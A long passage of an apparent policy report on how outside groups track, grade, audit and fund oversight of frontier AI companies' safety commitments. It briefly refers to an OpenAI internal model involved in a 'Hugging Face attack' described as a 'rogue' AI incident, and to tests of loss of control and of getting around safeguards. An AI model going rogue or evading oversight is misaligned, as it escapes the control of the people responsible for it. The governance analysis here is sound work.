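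The tracker also has to keep the old text and record later changes. Otherwise a company could drop a promise just before it came due, and anyone reading only the current policy wouldn't notice. The Midas Project's Watchtower records changes to the major companies' safety policies and violations of them. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern in which companies set aside commitments that conflicted with releasing a model. Since Watchtower collects changes and violations, it cannot show how often companies keep their commitments.

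### Does the policy exist?

Trackers have to check separately whether a company has a policy, whether the policy is good, and whether the company follows it, because a company may have a badly written policy or ignore a good one.

The easiest thing to check is whether a company has published a safety policy at all. In February 2025, when the companies' Seoul promises came due, the Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept them. Meta had published a policy by then and xAI a draft, but the Midas Project judged that neither had met every part of the promise. Mistral had published no policy and still had none in mid-2026.

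METR's comparison, last updated in December 2025, covers twelve published policies and nine possible elements of a policy. All twelve companies described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven said they would try to bring out a model's full abilities when testing it.

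METR quotes the relevant passages and gives no grades. Readers can see that Amazon and xAI had no conditions for halting development, but must judge for themselves how firm the other companies' conditions were. METR also has a stake in these policies, since it introduced the idea in 2023 and offers to help companies write them. It keeps a separate list of companies' current policies, *Published company policies*, and warns that a listing is not an endorsement.

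### Is the policy any good?

SaferAI grades what the policies contain. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. To score well on one criterion, a company has to state the most risk it will accept, for example, as a number of deaths from a biological attack. Firm promises scored higher than discretionary ones. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

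Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the companies were measured against older industries, which have had decades to develop their practices. So Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion. Most companies could apparently improve their policies a great deal by borrowing from each other.

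No company scored as high as 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms an outsider could verify, and the median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

A bad policy can also score well, because SaferAI checks whether a policy contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is wise. For example, a company might set a clear threshold that its models would cross only after becoming dangerous. SaferAI had helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its policy, which came third with 24%. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether it was too generous.

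#### What companies changed

Two companies rewrote their policies while Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI were working, so the researchers could compare the versions line by line. This comparison may have been SaferAI's most useful analysis. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August, it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and wrote only that it "may" notify law enforcement.

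Google DeepMind made similar changes. It had named three internal councils to oversee the policy, and replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". It removed a doubling of speed as an example of a substantial acceleration of AI research. It also allowed itself to justify releasing a model by arguing that it added little risk beyond what competitors' models already posed.

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They also point out that a company may change its public wording without changing what it does, or may have learned that its first version was a mistake. Outsiders cannot tell whether either happened unless the company explains the change.

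### Does the company follow it?

Public evidence is sometimes enough to show whether a company kept a commitment. xAI had committed in its policy to sharing its models' test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports those results.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest attempt to judge what companies do as well as what they write. For the July edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence until June 3 in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety policies, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven reviewers graded the areas closest to their expertise, and the institute averaged their grades.

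Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, so the institute gave it a C in its table, although it wrote C+ in the accompanying text. Google DeepMind also got a C and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Some of these grades reflect a gap between policy and practice. The reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, for example, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI had a strong record of outside testing, but it disclosed that employees were using the model widely before testers had finished.

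The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also struggles to tell a company with poor practices from one that publishes little. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers, and the reviewers disagreed about whether that deserved credit.

The Hugging Face hack showed the limits of public evidence. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the internal model involved had met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project's founder agreed. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for a model at that level even during development. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the rating and what safeguards it planned. Checking the answers would require access to OpenAI's tests and systems.

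A few companies have promised to let outsiders check their compliance. G42 committed to annual external audits. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for a review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the right person had signed a safety report without checking whether the report was correct.

### Comparing the results

The columns below cover different periods. SaferAI's scores and METR's comparison are for policies published by 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's grades are from July 2026.

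| Company | SaferAI's policy score, from Stelling and colleagues | Policy grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute | Conditions for halting development, METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | Yes |
| xAI | 16% | D | F | No |

The Future of Life Institute's scores are not fully independent of SaferAI's. The institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence on safety policies, although the institute's own reviewers chose the grades. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent scores would be.

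The trackers disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI scored Meta one point higher, while AI Lab Watch, a website that rates companies' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each tracker measures. Meta had made more explicit written commitments, while Google DeepMind did better when a tracker also counted safety research and model cards.

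Not all of these trackers have been kept up to date. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, and the Midas Project was still recording changes and violations that year. But the latest comparison of policies that METR lists is from December 2025. AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman runs alone, was last updated in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. His other site, which analyzed companies' safety claims, stopped at about the same time. The institute still used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research but had to add the newer work itself.

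#### How weights decide the winner

Suppose a tracker gives two companies scores out of five for having a policy, for the policy's quality and for following it. Company A gets 4, 4 and 1, and Company B gets 3, 3 and 3. With equal weights, both average 3.

If following the policy counts for 20% and the other two items for 40% each, A scores

0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4

and beats B, which still has 3. If following the policy counts for 60% and the others for 20% each, A falls to

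0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2

and B wins easily. The lead changes hands when the third item counts for exactly one third. Neither company has done anything different, so a reader who cares mostly about conduct needs the separate scores more than the total.

SaferAI fixes its weights in advance, which makes it easy to trace why a score changed, but the scores depend on SaferAI's opinion of what matters. The Future of Life Institute weights its six areas equally and lets each reviewer decide how much the items within an area matter. This allows expert judgment, but two reviewers who agree on the facts could give different grades because they disagree about which items are important.

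### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Earlier versions had defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and had committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not keep the risk acceptable, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the new version, Anthropic no longer committed to pausing on its own, but would consider it, depending partly on what its competitors did.

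Anthropic announced the change itself, so no tracker had to discover it, and people began arguing about it on forums the same day. Anthropic did better in this respect than xAI and Google DeepMind. Far fewer people would probably have noticed what those two companies had done without SaferAI's line-by-line comparison. Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's extensive public reasoning as evidence that companies can explain such changes.

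#### Had Anthropic broken a promise?

The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account from inside Anthropic, defended the move away from "hard commitments". It argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic had indeed written in the 2025 version that it might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own models would then add little to the risk. Stelling and colleagues also mention an argument that rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk, presumably because a finding of danger would force the company to stop.

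*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* acknowledged that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions.

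Both sides can be right. Anthropic revised its commitment, as the published text allowed, so a tracker that compares conduct with that text would find no violation. A tracker that also collected employees' statements would have recorded a stronger promise, which Anthropic did not keep. The most accurate entry for the written commitment is probably "withdrawn", which a simple list of kept and broken promises would leave out.

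In return, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and rules for outside review of those reports. METR's reviews have since shown that outsiders can find real faults in the reports. But a review can only criticize a decision to continue, which the old commitment was supposed to prevent.

#### What happened to the scores

Anthropic's overall grade in the AI Safety Index was C+ in both December 2025 and July 2026. One reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse it. Anthropic still got a B- for its policy, the highest grade among the nine companies, because reviewers credited its detailed definitions, threat analysis and provisions for outside review.

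Under the institute's grading method, even a severe penalty in one area could leave a company's overall grade unchanged. The six areas are weighted equally, so losing a full letter grade in one lowers the overall score by only about 0.17 points. A C+ covers scores from 2.3 up to 2.7, and Anthropic could have lost that much and kept the same grade.

SaferAI's method would have a similar effect. Its 65 criteria are not weighted equally, but if they were, a fall from 75% to 25% on one would lower the total by less than one percentage point. SaferAI's published score of 34% for Anthropic is for the version that still had the pause commitment. METR's comparison also describes that version, so someone reading it in late 2026 would find Anthropic among the companies with conditions for halting development and might not realize how much had changed.

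The reviewers said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pause commitments. An average is a poor way to report such changes. A tracker could instead list the few most important promises and whether each still stands.

### What companies object to

Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that publish their models' weights. Customers decide how to adapt such a model and can add their own safety controls. Mistral also argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on the power of a few companies.

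This objection is reasonable for some of the criteria. The index gives credit, for instance, for preventing customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But the objection does not explain why Mistral never published the safety policy it had promised in Seoul, since a company that releases its weights can still write down which dangers it tests for.

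Companies can complain that trackers reward paperwork. A careful developer with a short policy may score worse than a careless one with a long policy. Stelling and colleagues accept this but argue that a company should disclose the practices they look for. They also found that 16 of the 65 highest scores came from companies outside the leading five. Those companies may have better ideas, or may find it easier to make ambitious promises because their models are less likely to trigger them.

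Another dispute is about promises that depend on what competitors do. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that a company with fixed thresholds could be at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. But if every company measures itself against the others, one company that lowers its standards allows all of them to do the same. Marking down conditional promises in a tracker therefore means taking a side, though the companies' incentives are a good reason to do so.

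Axios noted that several of the reviewers who grade companies for the Future of Life Institute's index share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and the institute lists that statement among its own projects. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could lose credit on both while keeping every promise it had made. These two indicators probably have little effect on the final grades, but the index would be easier to defend without them.

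### Do the scores change what companies do?

In its summary of the index, the Future of Life Institute says it aims to create "reputational pressure" on companies to counteract the commercial rewards for neglecting safety. Max Tegmark, its chair, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, and pointed out that more than half of them had taken part.

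Participation in the survey has risen since the early editions, but not recently. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five of eight companies answered in December 2025. Five of nine did in July 2026, when xAI failed to respond for the first time since the index began. Answering the survey also doesn't mean that a company has changed how it trains or releases its models.

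The survey gets companies to disclose more. The institute used it to ask for unpublished information, such as details of companies' whistleblowing policies, and publishes the answers in full. Other trackers can then hold the companies to those answers.

There is less evidence that companies have improved their safety practices because of a score. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed policy, but according to the index, legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching at the time. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Even so, four of the leading developers weakened their pause commitments while several groups were grading them.

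The best evidence that criticism changes what companies do would be a company that fixed a specific fault soon after being criticized for it, when no law required the fix and companies that weren't criticized did nothing. The trackers have not published a case like that. The law may give their work more force, because California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own policy, although Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Trackers can now report broken promises to a regulator as well as the press, but the risk of a fine also gives companies a new reason to promise less.

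## What do governments buy or require from outside evaluators?

Governments buy tests, studies of how AI could cause harm, assessments of particular models and general advice. Most of the known contracts are small, and they last from a few months to three years. A law requiring companies to commission regular audits would give evaluators steadier work. Illinois has passed such a law, but its audits do not start until 2028, and equivalent federal proposals have not become law.

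### The European tender

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. In 2025 it advertised for contractors to help it assess these models' risks, dividing the work into six lots. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the total value at €9.08 million before bidding opened, while licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a July procurement listing, gave €9.33 million.

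| Lot | Subject | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI, with three subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | — |
| 3 | Loss of control | METR has a contract on this risk |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| 5 | Risks to society | Technopolis Group and partners |
| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | — |

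The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice describes similar tasks for the five lots that deal with risks. The contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a harm could occur (a "threat model") and at what point a model's abilities should cause concern. They build new tests that only the Commission can use, fit existing public tests into the same scheme, and write a standard procedure for reporting results. On request, they do more complex studies, such as red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model do something dangerous, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. They also brief the AI Office regularly on new models and incidents.

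FAR.AI leads the group that won lot 1 (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). The work will take three years. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat models, Nemesys Insights for weapons expertise, and Equistamp for building tests. SecureBio (2026) says it will supply its existing tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones for threats these miss, check the tests' quality, and build the software to run them.

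If the group decides that a model becomes worrying when it can solve laboratory problems as well as a trained scientist, SecureBio needs suitable problems and real scientists' scores on them, because a model's raw score means little by itself. People with doctorates scored only 38% on a set of biology questions that the UK AI Security Institute wrote, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). A model that scored 50% would be well ahead of these experts, but it would look mediocre to someone who did not know their score.

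The Commission decides what to do with the results, and under the AI Act it can ask a company to reduce a risk or restrict access to a model. An outside group that publishes a critical review depends on the company or the public to respond. A contractor whose findings reach the Commission may therefore have more influence, even if nobody else reads them. But tests that the Commission owns privately are less useful to other researchers.

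Governments buy from consultancies as well as nonprofits. One consultancy, Technopolis Group, is leading the work on risks to society until the end of 2028. Its partners include the Dutch research organization TNO, the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis already knew the AI Office and the rules because it had helped the office prepare the code of practice under the AI Act.

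### British and American contracts

SecureBio's agreement with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation allows up to $3 million of work, but it is a basic ordering agreement, which sets terms for future purchases without promising any. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* records a single order, for $331,800 (11% of the maximum), in October 2025. The agreement was due to end in August 2026, although the government had planned for up to four one-year extensions, according to GovSignals' *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*.

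Signature Science, a commercial scientific consulting firm, has the same kind of agreement, also with a reported ceiling of $3 million (Signature Science, 2025). It offers uplift studies in its own laboratories and staff who know chemical and biological threats, services which overlap heavily with SecureBio's work.

The British government paid SaferAI £63,542.92 to review how the government's own evaluator, the AI Security Institute, assesses risk. DSIT, the department that runs the institute, received one bid and awarded the contract directly, citing "absence of competition for technical reasons" (DSIT, 2025).

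In July 2025, the research organization Rethink Priorities UK won a much larger British contract as a partner for research and tests on hacking and autonomy. It was worth £5 million, twice the initial estimate, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). There were 18 bids, so groups that want the larger contracts will evidently face competition, which SaferAI may not have had for its review.

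The institute also wanted to "massively increase" its supply of tests for dangerous abilities, so it hired a company called Smarter Society to run a fund for outside evaluators, under a £2.3 million contract that lasted just over five months (DSIT, 2025). Other purchases are closer to advice. In an award published in January 2026, RAND Europe received £348,959 to spend six months developing ways to monitor the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water (DSIT, 2026).

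METR's influence in Britain is easier to trace through its methods than through contracts. The institute applied METR's time-horizon method to its own hacking tasks and found that the length of tasks models could complete doubled about every eight months up to mid-2025. It could do this without METR's help because METR had published the method. Publishing methods is good for safety and for METR's standing, but it also gives governments less need to hire METR.

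### How far the money goes

FAR.AI, SecureBio and Technopolis did not announce how much their shares of the EU tender are worth. If the Commission split the €9.08 million equally among the lots, each lot would get about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year for three years, which six organizations would share in lot 1.

In 2024 the British government paid £293,151 for twelve weeks of cyber testing, analysis of safeguards and advice, according to Contracts Finder (2024). This one contract gives a rough idea of what testing costs. A year at that rate would cost about £1.3 million, close to what an equal share of the EU tender would provide for all three years.

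Computing can be as expensive as staff. METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credit to analyze transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, more than SecureBio has received from its one recorded American order. The comparison is imperfect because those transcripts were unusually long and a set of biology questions costs far less to run. But tests of agents are becoming longer, and an evaluator on a fixed contract would have to cover the extra cost or run fewer tests.

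A deep assessment does not always need many people. METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 took the equivalent of two and a half staff for eleven weeks, or

2.5 × 11 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.53

person-years. If a year of one evaluator's time cost €400,000 (an invented figure), the staff would have cost about €210,000. An equal share of the EU tender could pay the staff for two such assessments a year, though only if the contractor did none of its other tasks. The harder thing to buy is what Anthropic gave METR for nothing, which was permission to come in.

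### How a law could make demand last

A law that requires annual audits provides work for evaluators as long as it is in force, whereas government contracts expire and companies can abandon voluntary arrangements, including those made to honor a pledge such as the White House Accord. Under such a law, evaluators could hire and train people in expectation of future audits, and a company that refused an audit would risk a penalty as well as bad publicity.

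How much work this creates depends on what the law requires. If ten companies each needed one assessment a year as large as METR's at Anthropic, the work would total about five person-years. A small nonprofit like METR could do that alone, so such a law might not create much of a profession. If five companies each had to host a team of six all year, the total would be 30 person-years, enough for several competing groups.

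The main laws and proposals differ in who picks the evaluator and what the evaluator can see.

| Measure | Status | Who chooses the evaluator | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | The Commission | The Commission can require access to models where necessary |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but linked to the AI Act | The developer | "Appropriate" access |
| California's AI safety law | Law | The developer, if it uses one | None guaranteed |
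| Illinois' audit law | Law, with audits from 2028 | The developer commissions the audit | — |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | The Commerce Department would license those who assess the largest companies | — |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license auditors | — |

#### Europe

The AI Act gives the Commission the strongest position. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that, from August 2026, companies would have to answer the Commission's requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. An outside evaluator working for the Commission could therefore benefit from the Commission's legal right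 of access, which no nonprofit has by itself, but only until the contract ends.

A developer that signs the code of practice agrees to have qualified outsiders of its own choosing evaluate its models for serious risks. The developer can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched properly for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception gives the AI Office a reason to keep outside groups in business even when it could do some of their work itself, because a shortage of qualified evaluators would let companies legitimately skip outside evaluation.

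#### The states

Most existing rules concern documents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that frontier AI rules in American states and abroad repeatedly require developers to write a safety framework, publish it and assess the model's risks. California's law follows this pattern. A developer has to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it can comply by saying that none did. The law gives people who track commitments more documents to review, but it creates only indirect demand for auditors.

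Illinois went further by requiring audits, but its law may never produce any if Congress overrides state laws before 2028. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An override would not hurt evaluators if the federal law replacing the state laws also required audits, but it would if Congress then weakened or delayed that requirement.

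#### The federal bills

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that June draft. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The timing helped the bill get attention. It came days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

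The bill defines a "large" developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. Large developers would need an annual independent audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. Very large developers would also need continuing assessments of whether the framework is good enough to limit catastrophic risks, according to BillTrack50.

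An accountant could do much of the yearly audit by checking records against promises, but judging whether a framework is adequate takes people who understand how models fail. That work suits METR or Apollo Research better, and only the largest companies would have to pay for it.

Only licensed "independent verification organizations" could do these continuing assessments. To get a license, an organization would have to show technical skill and independence from the AI industry. The independence requirement could be a problem for some of the best-qualified applicants. SecureBio, for example, licenses its tests to several frontier developers, as Mueller and Donoughe report, and Apollo Research has done joint research with OpenAI. A definition of independence strict enough to keep out auditors with a stake in their customers' success would also exclude much of the existing expertise.

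A company that broke the law could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Lori Trahan's office. Some of the companies concerned could afford the maximum penalty for a full year, $365 million for one violation, but it would cost them far more than an assessment.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the bill because it would create a market. They expect verification to become its own field, attracting engineers, auditors and eventually insurers, who now have no trusted basis for pricing catastrophic AI risks. They say METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and the big audit firms already have relevant skills. Freedman and Hadfield advocate this kind of system, and their argument is stronger on why companies would buy audits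 than on whether the audits would be good.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) is more cautious. It shares Cotra's concern that reliable methods are still lacking, and adds that experts disagree about the main risks. A law passed too early could therefore require companies to buy assessments that nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Evaluators would earn a steady income from the requirement, and might meet it with audits at the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

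The earlier Great American AI Act would have applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Its licensed auditors would have looked mainly for serious safety incidents, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Checking for incidents is narrower than judging a whole safety framework, but easier to do well, because an auditor can establish whether an incident happened.

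OpenAI supports a bill that would require independent audits of AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Support from a leading company improves the bill's chances, but Congress moves slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved eleven AI bills by September 17, and none had reached a vote of the full House.

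### Governments that test models themselves

A government can also respond to AI risk by hiring its own evaluators. Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit them to the National Security Agency before release. His plan would make regulation much stricter but might create no work for outside groups.

Some governments already have larger teams than the nonprofits they hire. The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. It was still recruiting contract staff in the summer of 2026 (EU AI Office, 2026). It can consult a panel of 60 independent experts (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2026). In 2025, it was one of three members of an international network of government institutes that ran the hacking tests in a joint exercise (European Commission,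 *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

Britain's institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, and over 60 people contributed to its report on them. It had written its own private tests in biology, chemistry, hacking and autonomy, and found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. Few outside groups could match that range of work. Britain is also paying for a new Centre for AI Measurement to help develop testing tools, according to DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026).

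The EU tender could speed up this change, since the contractors are building tests and software that the AI Office will keep and may not need SecureBio to run. However, tests become less useful as models improve, so someone has to replace them. Governments also struggle to hire. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, said most EU member states were "almost broke" and were losing technical experts to better-paid jobs in technology companies. He was talking about national regulators, but the AI Office recruits from the same pool.

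#### What governments don't publish

Government institutes test models from many companies and could easily rank them, but the British institute chose not to. It wrote that it aimed to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". It reported, for instance, that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as those of another model released six months earlier. It named neither model, so a company choosing between AI suppliers cannot use the result.

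The US center does name models, at least foreign ones. In 2026 it published an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's page for the center, titled with its current name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists among its tasks comparing American systems with those of adversaries and ensuring that the United States dominates international standards. Given these tasks, a European customer would have reason to want a second opinion on whether an American model was safer than a Chinese one, even if the center's tests are excellent.

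Under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the Commerce Department's AI center tests their models in classified settings before release, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Officials can therefore use information about weapons that no nonprofit could see. But the public will learn little about the results, so outside groups can still contribute by testing the same models and publishing what they find.

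#### When priorities change

The American agreements were already in preparation when the center was called the AI Safety Institute. The government awarded SecureBio its agreement after dropping "safety" from the name, so demand for biology tests continued after that change. By late 2026 the government had renamed the center again, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence". How much new demand there will be is less clear, because President Trump backed industry self-regulation in September, as IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported.

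A government's priorities also determine which outside groups it needs. The US center focuses on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. SecureBio's work fits that description well. The examples don't include loss of control, METR's main subject, but the EU tender has a separate lot for it.

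## Does it matter who pays the evaluators?

Who pays the evaluators matters because anyone who can end an evaluator's income has some influence over what the evaluator reports. But although METR takes no money from the companies it assesses, it still needs their permission to see anything important. In the best experiment on the subject, pollution auditors became much more honest after a reform that changed who chose them and who checked their work, as well as who paid them.

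| Source of money | Who can end it | What they probably want | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | Donors, by not renewing | Less risk from AI, though some also own shares in AI companies | METR, AVERI |
| Fees from the company examined | The company, by hiring someone else | A report that is credible and favorable | Apollo Research; FAR.AI, up to a limit |
| Investors and product sales | Investors, by staying out of the next round, and customers, by canceling | Growth and useful software | Apollo Research |
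| A shared or public fund | Whoever runs the fund, often a government | Accurate information, on subjects that the fund's managers choose | Gujarat's pollution audits; METR's small European contract |

Many groups combine these sources. Transluce is a nonprofit, but about 20% of its funding is earned revenue, according to its appeal *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, which has a target of $11 million for the year. Transluce wants to turn that revenue into a sustainable business and use donations for public-interest work that customers would not pay for. The appeal gives no figure for revenue from AI developers, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used Transluce's software for analyzing agents' behavior.

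### Donations

METR gets most of its funding from donations. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million in 2024 for a joint project between METR and the research organization RAND, and that about $17 million of it went to METR's work. In six months of 2026, METR raised roughly $71 million in commitments, more than four times that $17 million. It plans to spend the new money on risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents and tests of companies' monitoring, among other work.

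METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. A group with many donors can keep operating after losing one, provided that no single donor supplies most of the money. METR's list doesn't include amounts, so it doesn't show whether METR meets that condition.

Redwood Research's finances show how unsteady donations can be. Its annual revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million, according to the blog essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026). Part of the drop may be an accounting effect, since American nonprofits often record a multiyear grant in the year a donor promises it. Redwood kept working by spending its savings.

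Donors can also want a particular answer. People who give to reduce catastrophic risks from AI may be more impressed by an alarming finding than a reassuring one. This would bias an evaluator in the opposite direction from a company's fees.

#### Money from AI companies' staff

METR no longer accepts donations from employees of frontier developers, or donations that they direct. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described an earlier, looser rule in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, under which METR was open to such donations if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers.

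By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Fortune reported that some of this came from current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. Brundage said these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and would love to see more accountability. They may also own shares that would lose value if a strict audit delayed a product. This conflict is less serious at AVERI than it would be at METR because AVERI does not plan to become an auditor, but it does work on the standards that auditors would apply.

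Another of AVERI's donors is the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards for AI and wants auditors to check compliance with them. It has a commercial reason to want more audits, and probably accurate ones, since an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. AVERI takes no cash from frontier developers but accepts free use of their models, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026).

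#### Donors who own shares in AI companies

A donor can have a stake in a developer without working there. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and is the main funder of SaferAI, which ranks Anthropic first among AI developers. The essay also reports that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI, including on how it rates companies, and that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy.

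None of this shows that the ranking is wrong. SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, and it publishes its reasoning, so readers can look for favoritism. But Anthropic led OpenAI by only one percentage point in 2025, and a few generous judgments could produce a gap that small. An evaluator funded by an investor in a company it ranks should at least disclose the investment next to the ranking.

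METR's money is not entirely separate from Tallinn's either. He backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought METR donations.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety and has funded AVERI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded it, is married to Anthropic's president. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* disclosed, while he still worked at Open Philanthropy, that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He joined Anthropic in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his new job had influenced any grant. It estimates that Coefficient Giving supplies 30–40% of all funding for AI safety research, but its totals should be treated with caution because it gives the same figure, $336 million, for the funder's AI safety grants since 2017 and for its grants to every cause since 2011.

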